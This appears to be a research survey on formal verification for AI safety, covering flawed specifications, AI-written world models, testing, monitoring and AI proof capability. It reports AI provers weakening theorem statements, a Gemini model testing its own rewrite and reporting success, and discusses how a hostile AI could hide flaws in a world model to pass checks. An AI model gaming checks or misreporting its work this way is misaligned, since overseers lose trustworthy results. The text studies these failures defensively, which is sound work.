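*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's full account, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. This supports Bhargavan's point that most bugs turn up outside the verified part. It refutes the claim that the verified code had no bugs only if a specification counts as code. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but judged that it and Cryspen's libraries differed widely in how well they documented what was verified and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

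The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes and then adopted them, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient. Bhargavan later conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. CE Labs, named in Symbolic Software's title, is a cryptography company that Cryspen spun off in June, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

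### Making the task easier by weakening the statement

The errors in libcrux were accidental, but rewarding a generator for accepted proofs encourages wrong statements, since a weaker statement is usually easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the change can be. One theorem of calculus is that a continuous function on a suitable set of numbers reaches a maximum, so there is a point x in the set such that every point y has f(y) ≤ f(x). Swapping the order gives the statement that for every point y there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of every function because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both statements as well formed. If the second one got into a library under the first one's name, people might cite a trivial fact as a deep result.

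AI systems do make changes like this. *QED* (2026), a paper on a system for attacking open problems, reports that models sometimes strengthened an assumption or proved a special case and presented the result as the original theorem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned other engineers of the same behavior. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, gives an example from software. An early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that it had passed.

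Training can make a model alter statements more often. *GAR* (2025) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean and recorded how often it altered the statements it was supposed to prove. By the fourth round of training, the model had altered 74% of them at least once. A penalty for altering statements kept the figure below 40%, which is still high. *AIProver* (2026) tries to remove the incentive by telling the AI that it will get much more credit for a faithful statement with an unfinished proof than for a flawless proof of a weakened one.

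A statement can also change without any incentive to prove it. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones, where students most needed an accurate translation. For example, a student might multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects such a step as meaningless, so the system revised its translation until Lean accepted it, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake.

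### How often AI gets the statement wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI translates mathematics into Lean. They gave 227 statements from university textbooks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of the agent's translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 131 of those as faithful. People then reviewed the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, more than a quarter of the 198 Lean had accepted.

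One of the wrong translations concerned sets of matrices. The textbook claimed that a nonempty set of square matrices must contain the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse to be 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions, but it doesn't contain the identity. This convention is easy to forget, like the zero in Buzzard's example. The three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness, so even experts can disagree about whether a statement is right.

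Newer models do much better. Lean accepted about 95% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote without tools. A judge rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by other AI runs found real errors in only four of the 54. However, nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. The study suggests that the best models now seldom get an ordinary textbook statement wrong, but it doesn't give their error rate.

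Results for software are less encouraging, though they come from older models. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write specifications for 581 problems from programming contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, and the other leading models between 51% and 58%. The agents often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program.

Another benchmark reports a far lower success rate, but that rate depends more on how hard the required proofs were than on how good the specifications were. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications in Rocq, and the best model scored 28%. A specification passed only if the AI could prove that it accepted every correct example, and the same model could do this for only 30% of the specifications written by experts.

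The share of programs that a verifier accepts can be even more misleading. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the system's programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no requirement on their results. The system's prompt never asked for one, so the AI was not at fault. Still, the verifier had usually confirmed little more than that a program would finish and follow the rules of the language.

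Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a specification, yet between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed tests that the AI had not seen. They illustrate how this can happen with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass verification with a valid proof, even though it should return 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

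### Ways to check a statement

The simplest protection is for people to write the statement themselves, as users of comparator are expected to do. One reader of *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* does this with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in the statements are the reader's own and hopefully random, rather than deliberate manipulation. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) also proposes that a person check the question while the verifier checks the answer. But random mistakes still matter. People wrote the ML-KEM specification, and its two errors went unnoticed for about 18 months.

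At the other extreme, *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) lets AI choose what to prove and then prove it, with almost no human labour. The system produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in the software that flies a drone. This is a good way to look for bugs, because people can confirm a bug regardless of who wrote the specification that exposed it. The theorems offer much less protection against a hostile AI, which could choose to prove only harmless facts.

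Shared libraries reduce how much people have to read. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was short because it used a vetted definition from Mathlib. Once people have checked a definition, every later theorem can use it, so checking the definitions of the sporadic groups would be worth a lot of effort. But AI can add definitions faster than people can review them. *Pre-QED* (2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the gap between what a theorem covers and what people think it covers becomes the main risk.

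Specifications for software can also be tested on examples. Suppose a program must find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from 0, the right answer is 1. A specification that requires only a position containing 20 will accept 1, but it will also accept 3, which is wrong. A tester who tries only correct answers will therefore miss the missing requirement, which trying 3 would reveal. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) similarly used tests to expose specifications by Claude Opus 4.5 that were too weak, although the verifier had accepted the programs.

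Wrong answers that expose a bad specification are hard to think of. Agarwal and colleagues used "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs, and these exposed bad specifications that the official tests had missed. An AI judge that read the specifications instead of testing them missed 26% of the failures that testing found. Bugs from real projects are a harder test. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written requirements caught one in eight of the bugs in a large collection from Java programs, which is useful for finding bugs but would have let most of them through.

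Examples can't cover every case. An AI that knew them could write a specification that was right on those examples and wrong elsewhere, so the testers should keep some of them secret. Many mathematical statements can't be tested with examples, because they are about infinite objects that no computer can go through in full.

People can also check a mathematical definition by proving its expected consequences. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so it should be possible to prove this from a correct definition of the group, but normally not from a definition that also fits other groups. Similarly, the proof of Robin's inequality from the formal Riemann hypothesis is evidence that the hypothesis was not stated too weakly. People can also attempt proofs that should fail. If someone can prove that a drain that never shuts meets the tank's specification, the specification needs another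 requirement. *AIProver* uses a quick version of this test, in which the AI should be suspicious of its own statement if Lean's automatic tools can prove it unaided. In all these cases, people choose what to try to prove, and the untrusted AI can look for the proofs.

Finally, two people or systems can formalize the same requirement separately and ask for a proof that their versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues proved 113 of 183 pairs of translations equivalent, after their judges had accepted the translations. The other 70 pairs may also have been equivalent, since the proof search was short, and a more capable generator could probably settle many of them. If two versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong, and people can look at an example on which they disagree. But two authors who both forgot that Lean's natural numbers start at 0 would write equivalent versions of Fermat's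 Last Theorem, and both would be false. Two copies of one AI are especially likely to share such a mistake, or to agree on a deliberate one, so a person should write at least one of the versions.

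## What happens when an AI writes the world model

People can check a theorem's statement by reading it closely enough to tell whether it means what they intended. A world model must also be true of something outside the text. One line of the tank's model, for example, limits the inflow to 3 units a minute. Reading that line can't show whether the pipe can carry more, and neither can a proof, because every proof about the tank assumes this limit.

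The tank's whole model is one short rule. A model of a power grid might need many thousands of rules, more than most people would ever read, and the obvious way to get such a model is to ask an AI to write it.

### A valid proof about the wrong tank

Suppose an AI wrote the tank's model and limited the inflow to 3 units a minute, but the real inflow can reach 12. At a level of 89, the controller leaves the drain shut because the level is below 90. With an inflow of 12, the level would reach 101 a minute later, and the tank would overflow. Lean and every other sound checker would still accept the proof that the level never exceeds 93, because the proof is about the tank in the model.

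The AI might have made an honest error, such as misreading a table in the pipe's manual. It might have correctly reported ten years of readings, none above 3, that were all taken in dry weather and so didn't cover the dangerous conditions. Or it might have known that a storm drain feeds the pipe and left this out so that a controller that floods the building would pass the check.

All three explanations lead to the same line of Lean, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the model, but they differ in where the mistake is likely to be. Honest errors can be anywhere, including places where they do no harm. Gaps occur where nobody has taken measurements. A dishonest author would put the mistake somewhere that matters and that tests rarely reach.

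*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of honest error that closely resembles the altered tank. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a puzzle game without telling it the rules. The AI explored the game, wrote its guesses about the rules as code, corrected them when they failed, translated them into Lean and proved theorems about them. The researchers had made two levels impossible to win. Winning took at least 19 units of a limited budget on one level and 36 on the other, but the player had only 18 and 35.

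In six runs the AI produced six proofs that its level was unwinnable, and Lean's kernel accepted them all. Each proof also implied a minimum budget for winning, and two of these minimums were too high. One was 20 when the true value was 19, because the AI had missed a way to collect fuel. The other was 47 when the true value was 36 (or 37 by the AI's way of counting), because the AI had attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain had blocked it. If winning had stood for an accident, the proof that implied 20 would have certified a budget of 19 as safe when it was enough to cause one.

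The researchers then told the AI only that a more efficient way to win existed, and it corrected both models within four more attempts. This is encouraging, but it required someone to know that the answer was wrong. Pan and colleagues also extended five of the six proofs to the real game by searching the game's own program, but a natural system such as a river has no program to search.

### Whether trust has moved or shrunk

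The argument for accepting only checked outputs is meant to hold whatever the generator's goals are. It assumes that the world model covers the relevant effects, and the generator's goals can make that assumption false when the generator, rather than people, writes the model. The argument is still valid, but operators can rely on its conclusion only if they have some reason to believe the model other than trust in the generator.

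Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable answer to people who doubt that anyone could formalize the world well enough. It doesn't help against a hostile AI, which could keep the accurate model and hand over a different one.

If people find the world model as hard to judge as the outputs, they simply have to trust the model instead. For example, if the generator writes a new 50,000-line model for every controller it proposes, it can tailor each model to hide that controller's flaw, and the operators can't evaluate the model well enough to notice.

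People have to take less on trust if the model is much smaller than the outputs, applies to many of them, or can be tested. The 1,465-line description of the Sparc processor in Appel's proof-carrying code met all three conditions, although people wrote it. AI-written models can be short too. Across 25 games, Pan and colleagues' system needed a median of six types of object and ten rules, which a person could read in one sitting. If people finalize the model before the generator sees its tasks, one careful review covers every later controller, and a dishonest author has to guess which omission will later be useful.

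Moon and Varshney get close to the best case, because they model only the software layer around the AI.

A fixed model has its own weakness, because a generator searching for good plans can end up finding the model's mistakes. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model leaves out a serious harm in 1 plan out of 1,000. A plan picked at random will almost certainly be fine. But a generator that picks the plan with the least predicted harm may choose a faulty one every time, because leaving out the harm makes that plan look better than it is.

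### Testing on observations the AI hasn't seen

The natural safeguard is to withhold some observations from the AI and compare them with the model's predictions. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) used 10,000 withheld moves to test game rules that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as programs. Such tests are good at finding common mistakes, but rare ones are much harder to find, as Aguilar Martín (2026) showed with a small game resembling chess in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*.

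If the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, a tiebreak gives the win to the player with more pieces. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. Aguilar Martín gave a small OpenAI model the rules without the tiebreak and asked it to write a program, which had to match every move in about 40 random games. If a rule matters in a fraction r of games, a test of N games fails to detect that it is missing with probability (1 − r)^N. For the tiebreak, that probability is 0.975^40, or about 36%.

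Nine of 20 programs passed, and in all nine cases the tiebreak had decided none of the test games. A planner using these programs scored 34.5% against an opponent with the right rules, where an even match would give about 50%. With 400 test games, the chance of missing the tiebreak would have fallen to about 1 in 25,000. That is reassuring about honest omissions, but a hostile author would choose an omission with a much smaller r.

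More examples did not fix the programs. The AI wrote down the rules it was told but never worked out the tiebreak from games that showed it. Claude did infer rules in Pan and colleagues' study, but it was a newer model and could choose its own experiments.

The choice of test matters as much as its size. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a program that had memorized 10,000 moves reproduced all eight test runs perfectly, but scored only 30% on a test that exercised every branch of the rules. A neural network trained on the same number of moves scored 50% on that test, and 0% in an environment ten times larger. A program that an AI wrote from the text of the rules scored 100% in both cases. Explicit rules seem to carry over to new situations much better than learned patterns, provided the AI starts from the right rules.

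Testers should therefore check the situations that the generator's plans will lead to. Aguilar Martín built a second game as a trap, along with a faulty model of what its players can know. The model passed all 8,156 checks on random games, but a planner that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner revealed four errors. This remedy takes little extra work and is well worth using, but it needs a planner that people already trust. It also can't test the model on conditions that never arise during testing, such as a storm drain that opens once in twenty years.

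### Conservative bounds

An engineer who distrusts the limit of 3 can raise it, but measurements alone can't determine how far, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. The real system could behave very differently away from the measured points and still produce the same measurements. If a plan passes through unmeasured conditions, a method that never gives false assurance must therefore either decline to certify it or return a range too wide to be useful. Avoiding both outcomes requires assuming some limit on the model's error.

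Their method assumes a limit on how quickly the error can change. In its simplest form, if e(z) is the model's error under conditions z, then

|e(z) − e(z′)| ≤ L · |z − z′|

for some number L that people supply. Suppose the inflow depends on how far a valve is open. At 40% open, the model's figure is off by 0.2 units a minute, and engineers take L to be 0.1 per percentage point. At 50% open the error is then at most 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2. If the model predicts an inflow of 3, the real inflow is at most 4.2, and the old controller still passes because its drain removes 5. If L were 0.5, the inflow could be 8.2 and the controller would fail.

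Data can refute the assumed L. If a second measurement, at 42% open, showed an error of 0.7, the error would have changed by 0.5 over two percentage points, and an L of 0.1 allows a change of only 0.2. But data can't confirm L for conditions nobody has measured, so L has to come from another source, such as the width of the pipe, and the untrusted AI shouldn't choose it. Engineers' older simplified models often came with an error bound worked out in advance and a stated range in which it held. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) finds that learned world models have only much weaker substitutes for these.

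Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest allowing for some chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan with a valid proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and each step is a minute, this lower bound is 87% for a day but only 36% for a week, so ε has to be tiny for the bound to be useful. A hostile AI that writes the model could choose when it fails, so there may be no sensible value for ε.

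### Several models instead of one

Separate teams could each build a model, and the operators could demand a proof that works in all of them. Suppose three models limit the inflow to 3, 4 and 12. The old controller passes with the first two but fails with the third, so the generator has to find a controller that can handle an inflow of 12. The tank is protected as long as one model covers reality, even if the others are wrong. If only the third model does, a majority vote would accept the old controller, because the two wrong models would outvote the right one.

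The drawback is that the most pessimistic model sets the standard even when it is wrong. If one team puts the limit at 1,000, no affordable drain will pass.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses a related method, which keeps every plausible model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. The paper also describes a delivery robot, trained in a warehouse's main corridor, that finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it too, and the robot has never seen one there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the route as uncertified until there is more data.

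Models built from the same data can all have the same gap, and Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and components can make systems fail together. As with specifications, people should write at least one of the models or, if that isn't possible, an AI with different training and sources should.

### Monitoring and audit

Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA again recommends a run-time monitor. On the altered tank, the monitor would flag any rise of more than 3 units a minute. If the level jumped from 40 to 52, the operators would have about four minutes to shut off the inflow. If the level started at 89, they would get no warning before the tank overflowed.

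Pan and colleagues' results suggest that explicit rules could make good monitors. When they secretly changed how one game worked, the AI's rules rejected all 4,031 altered moves. The change was easy to detect, though, because each click affected at least 110 squares instead of 38. In another game, the rules wrongly rejected between 0.05% and 0.53% of normal moves. At those rates, a monitor taking one reading a minute would raise roughly one to eight false alarms a day, and people tend to ignore such alarms.

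The remaining safeguard is for people to examine the model itself. The thesis says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". It calls for tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the tank, such a tool could show that the safety proof depends on the inflow limit and would still work with any limit up to 5. The reviewer would then need to check only whether the inflow can exceed 5, which they could do by inspecting the pipe.

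Pan and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They put one false rule into a correct model and asked Claude to find a move for which the model's prediction was wrong. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. With a list of the rules that the proof relied on, it succeeded in 29. Pointing out the false rule helped only slightly more, raising the number to 30.

A list like that can show a reviewer a suspicious rule, but if the author left out a storm drain, there is no rule to list, and the reviewer has to think of it independently. An AI can help by suggesting things that might be missing, and people can check each suggestion more easily than they can check a report that nothing is missing. The thesis acknowledges that the benefit of AI help will depend on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

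For climate, epidemics and similar subjects, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. Such checks could still expose contradictions between a model's parts, but a model of the tank could pass them and still omit the storm drain.

### An author without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove the AI's motive for leaving things out of the world model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and others describe a Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part proposes theories of cause and effect that fit the data. The other uses those theories to estimate how likely any given answer is to be true.

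The system would weight each theory by how well it fits the data and how short its description is, then average the theories' predictions. Suppose the dry-weather readings leave a 90% weight on a theory in which the inflow never exceeds 3, and 10% on one in which storms raise it to 12. If the second theory gives a 20% chance of an overflow this year, the system reports a 2% risk. A guardrail that allows a risk of one in a million would block the controller. A system trained in the ordinary way might have learned only the first theory and reported no risk.

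An AI with no goals would have no reason to hide the storm drain, but people would need a way to know that it had none. Checked outputs were attractive because nobody had to know such things about the AI. With Scientist AI, people would again have to trust the system's design and training.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to justify that trust in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, the data must not have been selected maliciously, and dangerous predictors must be rare among those that training could produce. They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training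 would push it to do so.

This argument gives people better grounds for trust than they have with an AI trained to please its users, but much weaker grounds than a checked proof about each output. The system has to distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true" throughout its training data, and the paper lists requirements for that step but doesn't give a finished method. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, says the argument is "not an absolute guarantee" and that experiments still have to test its assumptions.

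*AI and World Models* (2026) objects that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both parts of the system. Without a workable theory of such networks, nobody can prove general results about them. The 2025 proposal concedes that a trained network would only approximate the ideal. Its short-term version would also start from an existing frontier model, which may already have aims of its own.

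Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by missing data from their argument. They measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, which can differ from the truth. If all the readings were taken in dry weather, even an honest predictor could underestimate the chance of storms.

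## How capable an AI must be to write the proofs and the models

A checker lets people use an AI without trusting it, but the AI still has to be good enough to produce something that passes. If only a superintelligence could do that, the method would come too late to make weaker AIs safe. The ability needed depends on whether the AI has to prove a statement that somebody else wrote, write software along with a proof that it works, or model something like a river or an epidemic. AI has improved at these three jobs at very different speeds.

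### Proving a given statement

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years. Hales, who led that project, lists examples of how quickly AI has changed this kind of work. In September 2025, AI from Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. In January 2026, another project turned much of a topology textbook into 130,000 lines of formal proof in two weeks. In March, Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, and two much larger projects followed.

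In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they ran on a general-purpose model, not one built for proofs. People occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as a theorem of Mazur's, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

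The agents built on a lot of earlier human work. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which, so each agent can see what to prove next. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. Success therefore depended on how people had organized the work as well as on the model.

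People took a larger part in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors and shows the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. The published proof is spread over more than 500 articles, and the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from it. In one case they found a problem in a published argument and had to use a different one.

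| Theorem | Time | Lines of formal proof | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 20 work-years | 500,000 | Wrote the formal proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million | Stated the goal, built the platform and occasionally set priorities |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million | Supplied a blueprint and directed the agents |

The times are not directly comparable, because many agents worked at once. If 40 agents had worked on Fermat's Last Theorem throughout, their work would have totaled 440 agent-days, or a little over one agent-year. The line counts overstate what AI accomplished, because its proofs tend to be wordy. Math Inc. later cut its sphere-packing proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

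Even so, formalization has become much faster. Han Yangmei (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that 15 people spent six years formalizing the odd-order theorem, one part of the classification. Between January and August 2026, a system from a team based mainly at Tsinghua University formalized that theorem and three others that build on it, passing doubtful cases to people. Less than three months later, Axiom announced that it had formalized the whole classification.

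A bigger caveat for safety proofs is that both large AI projects had a published proof to follow, and a new controller has none. The Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can also help find a proof nobody had, although a mathematician guided the early work.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it afterwards. Mathematicians who tried to clean up Math Inc.'s code for sphere packing in eight dimensions found it easier to start again from scratch. Code this hard to clean up is a serious problem in a mathematical library but hardly matters in a safety certificate, which only has to pass the checker. It would matter in an AI-written specification or world model, because people have to read those.

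### Writing software with a proof

AI has also become much better at benchmarks for verified software, though results vary widely. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) cites a collection of more than 12,000 problems and reports that AI initially solved only 27% of the ones in Lean. On another benchmark, CLEVER, the AI has to write a specification, a program and the proofs from a description in English. The best systems in the original 2025 evaluation did this for 1 of 161 problems.

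In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters repeated the CLEVER test with three general-purpose coding agents. By CLEVER's own rules, the best agent solved 59 problems. But they found that 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every one of these findings. On problems with sound premises, the agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. This figure relies partly on the agents' own judgement of whether their specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected the best agent's work.

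CLEVER's problems are short exercises. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on harder ones, supplying the formal specification and asking for a program and a proof in Lean. The best results were 77.2% on Verina, a set of mostly textbook-style tasks, and 48.1% on AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms. On tasks drawn from 108 real software libraries, where several functions have to work together, the best result was 22.2%. The AI could spend at most $30 and three hours on each task, and the models were older than today's best, so these rates probably understate what AI can now do.

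These tasks are hard partly because how a program is written affects how easy it is to prove correct. Suppose a program must find the largest number in a list. One version compares the first number with the largest of the rest. Its proof is fairly easy, because a proof by induction can follow the same steps. Another version goes through the list while remembering the largest number so far. It is shorter, but its proof needs an extra statement about what the program has remembered at each point, whatever number it started with. An AI that writes the second version without thinking about the proof may use up its budget looking for that statement. Li and colleagues had the AI plan the program and proof together, which raised success rates by 5 to 11 percentage points.

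An AI can also find the right idea and fail on a detail. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that works through a list of numbers. The AI had to prove that every number up to position i was within a certain range, given that this was true for the positions before i. An earlier system correctly treated position i as a separate case. It had the fact it needed about position i, but that fact was stated using a defined name, and the system never replaced the name with its definition. ProofCoder made the replacement and finished the proof.

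ProofCoder proved 60% of 280 lemmas about C programs and Linux kernel code, compared with 47% for the earlier system. Nobody knows whether every lemma in the set can be proved, so the other 40% may not all be failures of the AI.

AI can verify much larger systems when experts guide it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. People had written its 6,657 lines of code without verification in mind. The proof came to about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days, including building the method from scratch.

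One of the resulting theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. Even this simple behavior requires the file system, the division of memory between programs and the handling of several processors to work correctly together. The theorem is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything, and the project did not prove that one program can't leak data to another.

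Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to read the proofs, but they set out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper. So an AI in 2026 can supply the enormous amount of detail needed to verify an operating system, as long as people who understand the system decide what to prove and how to divide it up.

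### Modelling a physical or social system

World models are harder to score than proofs, because no kernel can check whether a model is true. The best measured results come from games. Even in the small puzzle games that Pan and colleagues used, two of Claude's six proofs about unwinnable levels rested on mistakes about the rules, although AI wrote tens of millions of lines of correct group theory in the same year.

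The xv6 project used a far larger world model, but people wrote its core, the official description of how a RISC-V processor works. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, devices and power failures. A processor is among the easiest physical systems to model, because its designers decide the rules and publish them. Even so, the project found an error in the official description. It also found, unexpectedly, that an ordinary program can put the processor to sleep, which was harmless but had to be allowed for in the proof.

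Nothing comparable seems to exist for a power grid or an epidemic that an AI has modelled by itself. Mathematicians have had Lean for more than a decade, but researchers still lack a common language for models of this kind. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA lists many specialized languages, such as those for continuous motion or random events, and describes work on a shared foundation that could combine them. The thesis puts cybersecurity first and leaves most physical systems until the tools are better.

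Expressing this lag in years would be misleading because the jobs have no common scale. One reason to expect it to last is that some models are harder to test than proofs are to check. An AI learning to write proofs can make millions of attempts in training and have each one checked automatically. For games and software, an AI can also test its models easily by running the real thing. But testing a model of an epidemic requires data from an epidemic, and the rare events that matter most for safety supply the least data.

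### Why ARIA stopped looking for its own generator

ARIA had set aside £18 million for specialized machine learning, to develop the AI abilities its gatekeeper programme would need. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it stopped selecting a team for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because many of the abilities would soon arrive "by default". Dalrymple also already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. ARIA put the money into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs instead.

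Later events support the decision. The Fermat proof came from a general-purpose model. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole lemmas to Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool, and letting it write the proofs by any method. In a preliminary comparison by Sosso and colleagues, agents based on Claude Code did best at proving programs correct. One specialized system came close, but the others were far behind.

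The generator will therefore probably come from one of the large AI companies. A sound checker works the same way whoever supplies the proof. But these companies sell general models, which are much more dangerous than a system that could only write proofs, because they can also write persuasive messages, break into computers and carry out tasks on the internet. The companies sell them for many such uses without requiring proofs. An organization that buys access to one can control how it uses the outputs, but not how the supplier or other customers use theirs.

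ARIA also hopes the companies will train their models on its tools. Dalrymple expects this to work well because a proof has to cover every case, which makes a kernel much harder to fool than a set of tests. That is true of a sound kernel, but Meituan's model learned to cheat by exploiting the weaker checks around the kernel. A generator trained with ARIA's tools could likewise learn to exploit any gaps in them.

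### What a proof costs

The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of words that a language model writes. At an illustrative price of $25 per million, these would cost $150,000, or about $5 for each of the 29,511 theorems, not counting the text the agents read. That is far less than years of expert work would cost. Smaller proofs cost even less. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

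For software, though, the usual alternative is to have an AI write the program without a proof. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of the operating system. According to Ammann's thesis, AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a team of people once did in months, and verification has not kept up. AI still failed on more than three-quarters of Li and colleagues' library tasks with a limit of $30 a task. A company that has to wait for proofs will often have fewer products than a rival that doesn't.

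Requiring a proof can also lead an AI to write a slower program. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20 steps. A program that reads from the beginning may need a million steps, but is easier to prove correct. If the specification doesn't mention speed, an AI may choose the slow program. Li and colleagues found that an AI could do this on two of their benchmarks, even using methods too slow to be practical, and they had to add instructions about speed.

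Proofs also have running costs, because changing a program may break its proof, which the AI then has to repair. These costs are falling, since ProofCoder proved more lemmas than its predecessor for about half the money. Proofs already make sense for software that many people rely on and that seldom changes, such as the core of an operating system, but they make less sense for a program that somebody will use once.

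### The circularity objection

If people can't write a good enough model of biology, an AI has to do it, but an AI that understood biology well enough to do so would already be dangerous. Suppose an AI could reliably predict which genetic sequences would let a virus infect people. Its operators could use the predictions to reject dangerous sequences, but anyone else with access to the AI could use them to choose dangerous ones. Because the guarantee depends on the model, this AI would have to exist before the guarantee did, and other people could run it without a checker.

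This makes it harder to answer the complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem elsewhere. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to turn neural networks into provable code, but they face a similar difficulty because the work may require an AI with human-level general intelligence.

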